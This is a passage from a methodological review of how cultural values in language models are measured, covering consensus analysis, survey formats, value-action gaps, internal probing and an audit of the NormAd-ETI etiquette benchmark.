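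The differences between countries hardly changed. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294. It fell most for Mistral Large, from 0.0168 to 0.0143, and least for DeepSeek V4, from 0.0231 to 0.0228. So the demographic mix explains only a small part of why models are closer to some countries than to others.

The conclusion is least secure for religion. Reweighting can only use people who are in the sample, so it can't make a country with very few Orthodox Christians resemble one where they are the majority. Religious denomination remained noticeably unbalanced after the adjustment and also had the widest gap of any characteristic. Results for some countries also depended on technical choices. Israel started about 0.02 below the average and rose to about the average under one way of handling extreme weights, but stayed near its original position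 under two others.

Comparisons with the lowest-scoring countries also depend on measurement invariance. Wightman and colleagues cite Alemán and Woods to support comparing these countries, but that study supported such comparisons mainly among rich Western countries, and the lowest scores were in the Balkans and the Baltic states.

### A different answer for abstract values

The role of country changed when the researchers used only 21 of the questions. These 21 make up a short version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which is based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. Each question describes an imaginary person, such as someone who wants to be rich or who follows family customs, and respondents say how much that person is like them.

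On these questions, country explained much less of the variation in people's alignment with the GPT and DeepSeek models and with Mistral Medium. Its explanatory power also fell relative to that of the demographic variables. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, for which country remained by far the better predictor of alignment.

The full set of questions also covers trust in the European Parliament, European unification, climate change and adoption by gay couples. Answers to these may depend heavily on a country's politics and media. For example, a person in Sweden and a person in Bulgaria can care equally about nature but disagree about whether governments will act on climate change. A broad questionnaire will record a national difference between them that a questionnaire about basic values would not show.

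Nationality can look more or less important depending on the questions, even with the same respondents and models, which is a problem of content validity. Researchers who report "value alignment" need to say whether it includes opinions on current affairs, because this choice affects which groups a model appears to neglect.

### Measuring agreement within a group

Studies that explain differences by country or class don't show whether a group has a shared view. Anthropologists test for one using cultural consensus theory, which Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder published in 1986. A researcher asks members of a community many questions without knowing the accepted answers, then infers those answers from the pattern of agreement, giving more weight to people who tend to agree with everyone else.

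Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied the theory to language models. Their calculation starts with a table that has a row for each respondent and a column for each question. They correlate every pair of rows, which produces a matrix of how similarly people answer. An eigendecomposition then finds the single pattern that accounts for as much of this agreement as possible. It gives three results:

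- **Competence** is how strongly a person's answers follow the shared pattern, scaled so that nearly everyone is between 0 and 1.
- **The consensus answer** to each question is the average answer, weighted by competence.
- **Variance explained** is the largest eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. A high value means that one pattern accounts for most of the agreement.

For an idea of what the last number means, suppose every pair among $N$ people has the same positive correlation $r$. The variance explained is then

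$$\text{VE} = \frac{1 + (N-1)r}{N}$$

For 60 people with a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.51. In a large group it is very close to $r$, so it roughly measures the average level of agreement.

The term "competence" is misleading because the score measures how close a respondent's answers are to the majority pattern. A Peruvian who disagrees with most other Peruvians gets a low score, however well she understands them. In several areas of life, some models scored higher than the human respondents because their answers were more typical, not because they knew the culture better than its members did.

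The method also has trouble with deeply divided groups. Suppose half of a country answers five questions 1, 1, 5, 5, 1 and the other half answers 5, 5, 1, 1, 5. Answers correlate perfectly within each half and perfectly negatively between the halves, so a single pattern, with opposite signs for the two halves, accounts for all the answers. Pothugunta and Lalor ignore the sign when they calculate competence, so their formulas would indicate total consensus and give everybody a competence of 1, with a consensus answer of 3 to every question, which nobody chose. Real countries rarely split so neatly, but a measure of agreement should distinguish such a split from consensus.

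### Three patterns of agreement

Pothugunta and Lalor took 146 questions in 12 subject areas from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. They used cultural prompting for ten countries with ten models, including GPT-4o, two Llama models and five Qwen models. They ran each model with six versions of the prompt, which produced 60 rows of answers for each country.

They then analysed the people and the models separately. "Consistency" is the share of questions on which the two consensus answers match after rounding. The "difference in agreement" is the models' variance explained minus the people's, so a positive number means the models agreed with one another more than the people did. The table gives the results for six of the 12 subjects. The researchers called five countries with high ethnic diversity "multi-culture" (Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and the United States) and five with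 low ethnic diversity "single-culture" (Armenia, Germany, Greece, Japan and the Netherlands).

| Subject | Consistency, multi-culture | Difference in agreement, multi-culture | Consistency, single-culture | Difference in agreement, single-culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 0.80 | 0.228 | 0.88 | 0.121 |
| Religious values | 1.00 | 0.167 | 0.80 | 0.176 |
| Science and technology | 0.36 | 0.202 | 0.48 | 0.150 |
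| Economic values | 0.28 | 0.139 | 0.32 | 0.082 |
| Happiness and well-being | 0.44 | −0.031 | 0.36 | −0.305 |
| Ethical values and norms | 0.34 | −0.101 | 0.50 | −0.216 |

Pothugunta and Lalor name three patterns. On corruption and religion, the models gave the consensus human answer but overstated how widely people share it (consensus inflation). On science and economics, the models agreed with one another, but often on answers that differed from the human ones (a heterogeneity gap). On well-being in the single-culture countries, the models agreed less than the people did and often gave different answers from them (a consensus gap).

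Models agreed more than people did on ten of the 12 subjects in the multi-culture countries and on eight in the single-culture ones. In both groups of countries, models agreed less than people did on ethical values and norms, the part of the survey that includes the abortion question.

The answer scales may partly explain why consistency is high on corruption and low on science. The corruption questions have four options and the science questions have ten. A half-point gap between two consensus answers is a much smaller share of the ten-point scale, but the answers are just as likely to round to different numbers.

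The well-being questions are also a strange test of culture because they ask how often the respondent's family has gone without food, medicine, cash income or shelter, or felt unsafe from crime at home. In a rich country, most people would answer "never" to most of them, because few people go hungry there. If someone gives the same answer to every question, their answers can't be correlated with anyone else's. Pothugunta and Lalor acknowledge that their method can't estimate differences in competence when answers are so uniform.

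This was the only subject where the difference in agreement varied significantly between the two groups of countries after correction for multiple tests. Differences in poverty are an obvious alternative explanation to ethnic diversity, since four of the five single-culture countries are rich and three of the five multi-culture ones are in Latin America.

Ethnic diversity is a poor guide to cultural diversity. Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2017), in *Culture, Ethnicity, and Diversity*, used survey data from 76 countries and found that ethnicity predicts people's values, but that values vary more within ethnic groups than between them. Countries with more ethnic diversity were not more culturally diverse. Pothugunta and Lalor class Germany as single-culture, but a summary from the American Economic Association gives it as an example of a country with a variety of cultures and little ethnic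 diversity, and Egypt as an example of the reverse.

### Sixty runs are not sixty people

The more basic difficulty is that the 60 rows of model answers vary because the models and prompts differ. None of the variation comes from differences between Peruvians, because the prompts don't describe any particular Peruvian. The rows are also far from independent, since they come from ten models, half of them from the Qwen family, that each answered six versions of a prompt with random word choice switched off.

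Most of the prompts asked how "someone from" the country would answer, the wording that Durmus and colleagues had used. This wording invites a typical answer, and 60 good estimates of the typical answer should be close together. For example, 60 demographers estimating the typical Peruvian's view of corruption would agree more than 60 Peruvians giving their own views. That agreement would not show that the demographers had ignored Peru's diversity, since they were not asked about it. Even an accurate set of models would therefore produce consensus inflation under this design.

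Noise can have the opposite effect. Pothugunta and Lalor repeated the analysis separately for each model, using its answers to the six prompts. Larger models were generally more consistent across prompts, and the least consistent were often the smallest, Qwen 7B and Phi-3, especially on well-being and ethical values. A small model whose answers change with every rewording lowers the measured agreement and can make the group look more human. As with distribution scores, a close match with people may therefore be partly due to noise.

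The variance explained also depends on the number of questions. With five questions, people's patterns of answers can differ in only four independent directions, so the variance explained can't fall below 25 percent, even if everyone answers at random. Chance raises it further above that minimum in a group of 60 than in a national sample of a thousand or more. With so few questions, the models would therefore appear slightly more united than people even if neither group had any consensus.

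Researchers could get better evidence by asking a model to play 60 different Peruvians, each with the age, job and home town of a real respondent, and comparing the spread of its answers with the spread of theirs. Jang and colleagues ran a similar simulation of 100 Americans, and their results suggest that GPT-4o understated how much Americans disagree. Researchers could run the same test in a second country with AlKhamissi and colleagues' 303 Egyptian respondents, since the survey already contains each person's answers.

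## Whether a survey answer shows a value

If a Peruvian tells an interviewer that abortion is never justifiable, a survey researcher takes the answer as evidence of what she values. Three things support that inference. She would probably give much the same answer to a different interviewer next month. Her answer fits with other things she does, such as how she votes and what she tells her niece. And because the same person does all of these things, one conviction could explain them.

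Researchers can test whether a model's answers are stable and whether they are linked to its behaviour. It is harder to say what would hold the value, because the same chatbot can play a Peruvian grandmother and a Finnish teenager within a minute, and neither role lasts beyond the conversation. If anything in the system holds values, the best candidate is the assistant that replies when nobody has assigned it a role.

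Researchers can judge how well a model imitates a culture's survey answers, or how it behaves, without settling whether it values anything. But a claim of resemblance, such as "this model has Finnish values", depends on inferring the model's values from its survey answers.

### With and without answer options

An early challenge to giving models questionnaires came from research on the Political Compass Test, which uses 62 statements to place respondents on a left–right axis and a libertarian–authoritarian one. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that most earlier studies had forced models to pick one of the test's options. Models gave substantively different answers when they weren't forced to choose. Their answers also depended on how the prompt forced a choice and how the statements were paraphrased, and changed again when models could write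 freely, as they do for real users.

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test as a consistent basis for large comparisons, and cites a finding by Rozado that models lean in the same political direction on different tests. This can be true even if a model changes many of its answers, since its overall score can stay on the same side of the centre. Wright, Arora and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Tropes* that similar justifications recurred across models and prompts, even when the stances differed.

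Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, used Röttger and colleagues' approach to study culture. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map and Hofstede's 24 questions. Each model played a person from Germany, Bangladesh or the United States. The questions came with the survey's own options, with those options reversed, with no options but an instruction to take a clear stance, or with no options and an invitation to answer freely. GPT-4o then matched each open answer to a survey option, and the researchers agreed with about 96 percent of the 200 matches they checked.

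They concluded that models align more strongly with cultures when nothing forces their answers. For the map questions, the evidence is mostly a count of how often each format performed best. The closed format had the most exact matches in 33.3 percent of cases with English prompts and in 20 percent with prompts in the local languages. But with four formats, each would do so about a quarter of the time by chance. The Bengali figures also seem to repeat the English ones, shifted by one column, so the English results are more reliable. The table averages the English results over the five models. The first number in each cell is the percentage of exact matches with the country's survey answers, and the second includes partial credit for near misses.

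| Country | Closed | Closed, reversed | Open, clear stance | Open, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 44 / 69 | 34 / 71 | 28 / 60 | 32 / 72 |
| Bangladesh | 52 / 73 | 44 / 73 | 46 / 78 | 48 / 72 |
| United States | 34 / 59 | 28 / 55 | 38 / 69 | 40 / 67 |

The closed format alone had the most exact matches in six of the 15 model-country pairs, and each open format did in one. The remaining pairs were ties. On partial credit, an open format scored highest in ten of the 15. This may be because free-text answers tend to be hedged, which places them near the middle of the scale, where they are seldom exactly right but never far off.

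On Hofstede's dimensions, every statistically significant correlation came from an open format. However, only three of the 60 English correlations were significant, and chance alone would produce about two. The correlations also depend on arbitrary constants, because they are calculated by ranking the six dimensions against one another, as Cao and colleagues did.

Even if models scored clearly higher with the open formats, that wouldn't show that those formats measure better. If a model imitates Bangladeshis poorly, an accurate format should give it a low score.

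When the models played Germans or Americans, about 5 to 7 percent of their open answers fitted no survey option, so the closed formats could not have captured them. Most of these answers were about God or abortion. In one response, the model left the decision about abortion to the individual woman, in consultation with her doctor and loved ones. Kabir and colleagues think such answers reflect the secular, individualist values of the two countries. Safety training could produce the same words, but a general habit of caution doesn't explain why the models gave no such answers when they played Bangladeshis. The abortion response also reads like a real and fairly common view that doesn't fit on a scale from "never" to "always justifiable".

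*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result and concludes that multiple-choice scores overstate how well models' open answers match local custom. It tested models on 9,261 everyday scenarios built from published profiles of 75 countries. In one, a guest at an Indonesian birthday party hands the host a wrapped present. By local custom, the host should set it aside to open later. Models either chose between two options or gave advice in their own words, and two other models compared that advice with the documented custom.

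But a model that guesses between two options is right half the time. If it knows a share $k$ of the customs and guesses the rest, its accuracy is $a = k + (1-k)/2$, so $k = 2a - 1$. The table applies this correction to the results where only the country was named, with values in percent.

| Model | Two options | Corrected for guessing | Own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.6 | 51.2 | 58.2 |
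| Gemma 3 12B | 83.7 | 67.4 | 63.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 87.3 | 74.6 | 74.5 |

The correction is rough because models don't guess at random, but it removes most of the gap. So in both studies, the scoring rule strongly affects which format looks better.

### The same people in both formats

Neither study had people answer the open questions. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) fill that gap in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* with Re³Culture, a dataset covering 924 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The researchers screened participants for lasting ties to the culture, such as long residence, family background and how they identified themselves.

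All participants completed Hofstede's questionnaire and the 21-question Portrait Values Questionnaire. They then picked situations they considered realistic, important in their culture and likely to distinguish it from others. One question was whether neighbours should press residents to keep their air conditioning at 25°C during a heatwave. For each situation, participants ranked the values behind their judgement and wrote an answer. They did all this twice, once based on their own views and once based on what their community expects.

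One study gave the same tasks to models from several countries, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4. Telling the general-purpose models to play a member of the culture, or a participant with a particular age, job and other characteristics, brought their Hofstede scores closer to the human scores but did not consistently improve their rankings of values in concrete situations.

This is good evidence against using a questionnaire as a substitute for other measures. The human scores came from new respondents who had answered the same questions as the models, so the mismatch between Hofstede's published scores and the 2013 questionnaire doesn't affect the result. Yao and colleagues had also kept only situations where models' role-played answers differed between cultures, which should have made role-play more likely to help. The evidence is limited because the "open-ended" score compares only the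 values that models picked from a short list, not what they wrote.

The human results are just as relevant, because they show how well a questionnaire predicts people's judgements in particular cases. Yao and colleagues took pairs of values that a participant had ranked differently in some situation and checked whether the participant's own questionnaire answers put them in the same order. The orders matched in about 53 percent of cases, against 50 percent for guessing. GPT-5.4 had sorted the values people chose into ten broad types, and its mistakes would bring the figure closer to 50. The result also covers only situations where values conflict. Still, if people's questionnaire answers predict their judgements so poorly, a mismatch between a model's survey answers and its behaviour in other tasks can't by itself show that the model has no values.

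People's priorities also varied by topic. On law and social justice, participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction (0.201 against 0.153, as shares of all the values they ranked). On personal life choices, they gave self-direction much more weight than conformity (0.361 against 0.115).

A survey answer also does not identify the value behind it. Two Singaporeans both said that neighbours should leave the air conditioning alone. One had ranked educating people with facts first and the careful use of resources second, while the other had ranked people's freedom to choose first. A survey item that recorded only their verdict would count them as agreeing.

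In nearly every culture tested, the role-playing models' answers were closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what participants valued themselves. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman's argument about stereotypes would lead us to expect this, since models and people asked about their community may both be reporting its reputation.

### Stated values and chosen actions

Some studies test the link between stated values and behaviour by having a model state its values and then act. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compared the values that six models stated with the actions they chose across cultural and social settings. It found substantial gaps, which varied in size by value, culture and topic. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) had models write dialogue for 4,941 scenarios. The dialogue consistently departed from the models' stated values, even when the models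 explicitly reasoned about those values first. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue reduced the mismatch more than intervening in the reasoning did.

The "actions" in these studies are still text about imagined situations, like the choices in the MIT cover-letter test. Zhou and Ackerman's experiment with charity prizes came closer to real behaviour. In that experiment, the outcomes that models ranked highly had no detectable effect on how well the models worked.

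A gap between a model's survey answers and its actions weakens the case for treating those answers as evidence of its values, but it isn't decisive. People who sincerely value their health sometimes skip the gym. It would be more useful to measure how much better than chance stated values predict actions, for models and for people on the same tasks, because a model could fall well short of its stated values and still follow them more often than chance.

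### What people name when asked about their culture

Researchers who measure culture with a values survey assume that values are the part worth measuring. *Cultural Authenticity* (van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026) instead used an open question, asking people in nine countries which "cultural artifacts, practices or other attributes" they considered most important. A model sorted the answers into 11 categories. On average, 45 percent of the mentions concerned architecture and physical spaces, 14 percent customs, 7 percent food, and about 7 percent values, norms, beliefs and morality combined. The word "artifacts" probably led people to name temples and monuments, and people may not think to mention values they take for granted. Even so, a score based only on values leaves out most of what these respondents named.

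The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku each write 425 texts about each country, and counted which categories came up. GPT-4o and Claude matched people's priorities less well in countries culturally farther from the United States, but Gemini showed no such trend. All three models covered the categories much more evenly than people did. Van Liemt and colleagues compare this to a tourist's view of a culture, but that description is odd because the local people mostly named buildings and places.

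Part of the evenness comes from the method, which counts each category once per answer, however much space it gets. A person who writes "the Berlin Wall" mentions one category, while a model that writes several paragraphs mentions many.

The most striking number in the study is a correlation of about 0.97 between the errors of any two models, which van Liemt and colleagues see as a sign of bias shared across the industry. But each error is the model's percentage minus the human one, and the human percentages are the same for every model. They vary a lot across categories, with a standard deviation of about 12 points. Suppose that two models had completely unrelated profiles, each varying by only 2 points around an even spread. Their errors would correlate at

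$$\frac{12^2}{12^2 + 2^2} = 0.97$$

The figure mainly reflects how uneven the human answers are. Correlating the models' profiles without subtracting anything would show whether the models describe cultures in similar ways.

### Evidence from inside the models

If answers depend this much on the format, it might be better to examine the computation behind them. As a model processes a prompt, each layer of its network represents the text as long lists of numbers called hidden states. Arif and colleagues recorded these just before the answer began, with and without a country in the prompt. Naming the United States changed the hidden states least in all three models, and naming other English-speaking countries also changed them less than naming most other countries did. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) also found English-speaking defaults, after breaking hidden states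 down into features that people can interpret.

This broadly agrees with the survey studies, where default answers resembled those of rich Western countries. But Arif and colleagues wrote all their prompts in English, which may itself have elicited English-speaking norms.

Countries with similar World Values Survey answers also tended to have somewhat similar hidden states. Across 43 countries, the correlations were 0.34, 0.28 and 0.52 for the three models, so survey distances account for between 8 and 27 percent of the variation. However, neighbouring countries share religions, languages and histories, and a model that had learned only those facts could show a similar pattern.

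Another of their experiments shows that a single answer is weak evidence of what a model contains. They added a false custom to the prompt, such as Indonesians opening presents immediately. In scenarios that Llama had answered correctly when given only the country, it now gave the correct answer only 25.5 percent of the time. When the researchers blocked the model from drawing on the false sentence as it answered, the figure rose to 88.9 percent, which shows that the prompt had overridden knowledge the model still had.

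How the prompt presented the false custom affected accuracy the most. When the custom came from a guide to local customs, 5 to 7.5 percent of answers across the three models were correct. When the user briefly expressed doubt about it, 43 to 91 percent were correct.

*Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) also found that models contain knowledge of mythology that they suppress when they answer. In *CulTrace*, Yu, Arora and colleagues (2025) traced questions through a model's layers and found that it settled on the relevant culture later, and with more confusion, when that culture was less represented. These findings concern what models know about cultures, which is evidence about imitation rather than the models' own values.

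Two other studies come closer to measuring values. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) turned the ten Inglehart–Welzel questions into dilemmas. For example, a model decides whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones, instead of rating the importance of religion. The researchers measured the probabilities that three small models assigned to the two options.

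When asked survey questions directly, Llama refused up to 30 percent of the time, and 40 percent of Qwen's answers were a 5 or 6 out of 10. The dilemmas avoided both problems and placed every model further towards secular and self-expression values than the survey did. If the dilemma results are accurate, the survey results were in the right direction but understated how strongly the models lean towards those values.

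Choices in dilemmas can show whether a survey answer reflects a value only if the dilemmas measure the same thing as the survey. Dang and colleagues tested this on 65 Vietnamese people and found that their survey answers were related to their dilemma choices on six of the ten topics by at least one statistical test. A dilemma also brings in new considerations, such as which holidays an office already observes. For example, a devout Hindu whose office closes only for Christmas might welcome elective holidays.

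Dang and colleagues then altered the models' hidden states directly, adding a pattern that pushes a model towards one end of an axis. The model's choices moved along that axis as intended, but they also moved along the other axis by 72 to 81 percent as much. They point out that the two axes also correlate across real countries, at 0.47. The pattern may also represent something broader, such as a generally progressive or agreeable manner, in which case the models would have one disposition where the map shows two.

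*BACH-V* (2026) offers the best evidence for stable values. It found distinct internal patterns for different values. These patterns carried over from abstract concepts to concrete decisions, and altering them changed the decisions. On Borsboom's view, validity requires this kind of causal evidence. But the study dealt with human values in general rather than cultures. A model also needs some representation of honesty to recognise it in a story, so it can have the concept without holding the value.

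### No values, context-bound values or badly measured ones

The claim that models have no values to measure rests on evidence that their answers shift with changes that shouldn't matter. A person who cares about religion cares about it whichever end of the scale comes first. When Kabir and colleagues reversed the answer options, GPT-4o's exact matches with Bangladesh fell from 80 to 40 percent, and it is hard to see how a conviction could explain that drop. However, models also lean the same way on survey maps, in dilemmas and in their hidden states, which a system with no dispositions at all wouldn't do.

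That shared lean is the best argument that models have stable values which surveys measure badly. But if bad measurement were the only problem, results from better instruments should agree on more than the direction of the lean, and so far they don't. Role-play that improves a model's questionnaire score barely changes its judgements in particular situations, and the distances between countries inside a model only loosely match those in the survey.

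The view that models have context-dependent values fits most of the evidence, including Trhlik and colleagues' finding that exchange rates between outcomes depend more on the task than on the wording of the prompt. The participants in Re³Culture also changed their priorities with the topic, which doesn't mean that they have no values. A person can give a reason for favouring conformity in court and independence in choosing a career, but not for changing an answer because the options were reordered.

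So models probably lean broadly towards secular and self-expressive answers and have more specific dispositions that depend on the task, but their answers are also quite noisy. Whether to call the dispositions values is partly a matter of definition. A survey score is fair evidence of the broad lean, but weak evidence of how the model will behave in any other setting. The case for stable values would be stronger if a model's default survey answers predicted the advice it gives on other topics, under prompts that look nothing like a survey. None of these studies has shown that for cultural values.

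## An audit of the NormAd etiquette benchmark

*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2025) introduced NormAd-ETI, a benchmark built from short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. It tests whether a model knows what people in a given place consider polite. Unlike a values survey, it doesn't need rating scales or questions about abortion, and it doesn't require the model to hold values. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues class it as a preference benchmark. In November 2026, Singh and colleagues published an audit of NormAd-ETI and found serious validity problems unrelated to surveys.

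### Three labels, three levels of context

The benchmark is based on the Cultural Atlas, an online guide to national customs. According to the preprint, *NormAd* (2024), GPT-4 turned the guide's entries into an abstract value, a more specific rule of thumb, and a story of up to five sentences. Each story ends by asking whether what the character did was socially acceptable. The label is "Yes" if the character follows the rule, "No" if the character breaks it, and "Neutral" if the story has nothing to do with the rule. The current release has 2,615 stories, with 943 labeled Yes, 875 No and 797 Neutral.

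GPT-4 was instructed not to mention any nationality or place in the story. The model under test sees each story with the rule, with the value and a country, or with a country alone, and must answer "Yes", "No" or "Neither". The three versions are meant to show how well models adapt as the context becomes less specific.

The third category is labelled "Neutral", but the instructions to GPT-4 gave the right answer as "Irrelevant", and the option offered to the models is "Neither". These words don't mean the same thing. Someone might answer "Neither" about an action that a rule clearly covers, because the action seems neither polite nor rude.

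In the original study, the five best models got only 42 percent of the Neutral stories right on average, even when given the rule, while people got 98 percent. Rao and colleagues suspected that the models were overconfident and too inclined to agree.

### Maria's visit

Singh and colleagues think the question is part of the problem, because to answer correctly the model has to decide whether the norm applies to the story (applicability) and, if it does, whether the action follows it (conformity).

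In one Neutral story from the paper's appendix, Maria arrives early, greets her host warmly and thanks her before leaving. The accompanying rule is to dress neatly and not wear old or dirty clothes. This rule doesn't apply to anything Maria does, so the right answer is "Neither". GPT-5.6 gave that answer when the prompt included the rule.

At the next level, the prompt named Peru and the value of personal presentation, which it confusingly labeled a "rule-of-thumb". GPT-5.6 now answered "Yes", but it answered "No" when the prompt gave only "Peru". Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, didn't answer "Neither" at any level. Peru has no real connection with the story, whose source material was about Austria.

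Both of GPT-5.6's wrong answers are defensible. Peruvians presumably have views on guests who arrive early and on guests who thank their hosts, and nothing in the prompt indicates that the story is paired with a rule about clothes.

### Scoring the two decisions separately

Singh and colleagues gave seven models two new versions of the task to separate decisions about conformity from decisions about applicability. The conformity version allowed only "Yes" or "No" as answers, and they scored it on the 1,818 stories with one of those labels. The applicability version asked whether the rule, or the country's norms, had any bearing on the action, instead of whether the action was acceptable.

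Plain accuracy would be misleading for applicability, because a model that said the norm applied to every story would be right 69.5 percent of the time. The audit therefore uses Youden's J, which the statistician W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for medical tests:

$$J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

For conformity, sensitivity is the share of Yes stories in which the model accepts the action, and specificity is the share of No stories in which it rejects the action. With the rule in the prompt, Mistral-7B accepted 99.0 percent of the actions that followed the rule and rejected 86.1 percent of the violations, so

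$$J = 0.990 + 0.861 - 1 = 0.851$$

A perfect model scores 1. A model that accepts everything scores $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$, as does one that rejects everything. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* calls a medical test with a negative J misleading, since its results tend to point the wrong way. J doesn't depend on how many stories have each label, because each rate is calculated from stories with only one of the labels. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* illustrates this with medical simulations in which the two rates stay the same however common the disease is.

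The first two rows of the table give averages over all seven models. The other rows separate the two frontier models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, from the five small open-weight models.

| Models | Decision | Rule | Value and country | Country alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | Applicability | 0.629 | 0.237 | 0.045 |
| All seven | Conformity | 0.876 | 0.679 | 0.534 |
| Two frontier | Applicability | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
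| Two frontier | Conformity | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Five small | Applicability | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Five small | Conformity | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.46 |

Given only a country as context, the models could barely distinguish Neutral stories from the rest, though most could still judge conduct fairly well. Their J scores were near zero for opposite reasons. Ministral-3B labeled the country's norms irrelevant in 99 percent of the Yes and No stories, while Gemini did so in only 2 percent.

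### What the country alone leaves out

A story is Neutral only relative to the rule it is paired with. When the prompt names only a country, such as Peru, a model can't tell which of that country's many customs the story should be judged against. Singh and colleagues conclude that the low country-level scores reflect this missing information as well as any lack of cultural knowledge.

Their conclusion could be stronger. At this level the applicability question is whether the country's norms apply to the action, and in a story about greeting a host, they almost certainly do. The dataset counts that answer as an error, so a model that knew everything about Peruvian manners could do worse on Neutral stories than one that picked "Neither" at random. Because the question has changed but the labels haven't, the fall in applicability from 0.629 to 0.045 is weak evidence that models lose an ability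 when they see less context.

This matters for the benchmark's main result, the drop in accuracy as the context becomes vaguer. With the original prompt, the seven models averaged 78 percent accuracy when given the rule and 55 percent when given only the country. Neutral stories make up 30 percent of the dataset but account for a little over half of that drop.

A model that judged every Yes and No story correctly but never answered "Neither" would score 69.5 percent. Gemini came close to this when given only the country. It scored 65.3 percent, getting about 94 percent of the Yes and No stories right and none of the 797 Neutral ones. Someone who saw only that score would think that Gemini often misjudges foreign manners.

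Models with similar totals can also make different errors. GPT-5.6 and the far smaller Qwen3.5-4B both scored about 56 percent at this level. GPT-5.6 accepted 97 percent of the proper conduct but caught only 62 percent of the violations. Qwen3.5-4B was stricter, accepting 78 percent of the proper conduct and catching 70 percent of the violations. It also recognised an eighth of the Neutral stories, compared with 1 percent for GPT-5.6.

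The original study compared the models' results with a human accuracy of about 90 percent, both when the models were given a country and a value and when they were given only a country. But the human judges, three each from China, India and South Korea, saw both the country and the value, and they judged only 12 stories per country. Nobody has measured how well people do with the country alone, and Peruvians would probably get Maria's story wrong too.

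### Asking two questions instead of one

If one answer mixes two decisions, a remedy is to ask about each separately. This works only if the model's answer about whether the rule applies doesn't depend on whether the character behaved well. Checking this is a test of discriminant validity. The rule applies in both Yes and No stories, so the rate of "does not apply" answers should be equally low for both. Singh and colleagues call any difference between the two rates the conflation gap.

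When the prompt included the rule, the gap was less than one percentage point for each of the two frontier models and 55 to 60 points for Mistral-7B, Gemma-4B and Ministral-3B. Mistral-7B's figures imply that it labeled the rule inapplicable in roughly 9 percent of the stories where the character followed it and 65 percent of those where the character broke it. It seems to have used "the rule doesn't apply" to mean that the character didn't follow the rule.

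The two small Qwen models also failed, but much less badly, with gaps of 6 and 11 points. Their applicability scores of 0.755 and 0.721 were not far below the frontier models' 0.81. So the separate question works poorly for three of the small models and imperfectly for the other two.

Singh and colleagues suggest that small models may not represent the two decisions separately. One of their experiments makes that less likely, at least for Gemma-4B. When they asked it to write a short rationale before answering, its gap fell from 56 points to 15. The model's weights were the same in both runs, so much of the confusion must have come from how it had to answer. However, the two runs also used different software, and each condition was run only once.

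The frontier models gave clean answers, but their applicability scores in the country-level condition were still only 0.11 and 0.15, because no wording of the question can supply the missing rule.

### Redefining "Neither"

A simpler fix would be to keep the single question and explain what "Neither" means. The audit tested four new prompts. The first defined only "Neither", as the answer to give when the norm doesn't apply, and the second defined all three answers. The third, a control, only had the model choose "Neither" when the situation was "neither clearly A nor clearly B". The fourth had four options, which combined whether the norm was relevant with whether the action seemed acceptable. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the seven models.

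| Prompt | Neutral, with rule | Yes/No, with rule | Neutral, country alone | Yes/No, country alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47 | 92 | 5 | 76 |
| Defines "Neither" | 80 | 79 | 17 | 70 |
| Defines all three answers | 73 | 93 | 8 | 75 |
| Vague control | 66 | 89 | 19 | 68 |
| Four options | 94 | 55 | 69 | 36 |

When the prompt included the rule, defining all three answers helped the models recognise many more Neutral stories, and they did no worse on the others. So some of the weakness that Rao and colleagues attributed to overconfidence was probably a misunderstanding of the word "Neither". But the vague control, which doesn't mention whether a norm applies, produced most of the same improvement, so much of the gain may have come from drawing attention to the third option.

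No prompt helped with the country alone. The four-option version seems to, since it raised correct answers on Neutral stories from 5 to 69 percent. However, the models also put 59 percent of the Yes and No stories in the "not relevant" category. Youden's J for recognising a Neutral story is then

$$J = 0.69 + (1 - 0.59) - 1 = 0.10$$

The models had mostly become more likely to call things irrelevant, regardless of the story. Even at the rule level, where the definitions did help, a single total doesn't show whether an error was about applicability or conformity.

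### Uses that survive the audit

When the prompt includes the rule, NormAd-ETI can test whether a model applies a stated norm to a case. Both frontier models had a conformity score of 0.96 or higher, so the Yes and No labels seem to follow from the rules quite consistently. This is closer to a reading test than a test of cultural knowledge, and Rao and colleagues say that the task at this level amounts to comparing two texts.

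The Yes and No stories that name only the country are more useful for studying cultural knowledge, because the model has to supply the custom itself. They also separate models well, with conformity scores from 0.098 for Ministral-3B to 0.878 for Gemini. A high score means agreement with the Cultural Atlas, which records only each country's dominant customs, as NormAd acknowledges.

It may also partly reflect general politeness. In one story, with Egypt as the country, Sarah greets everyone present before sitting down. A model could get this right without knowing anything about Egypt. Running the conformity test with no country in the prompt would show how much the country adds. The original study included a condition without context, but the audit did not.

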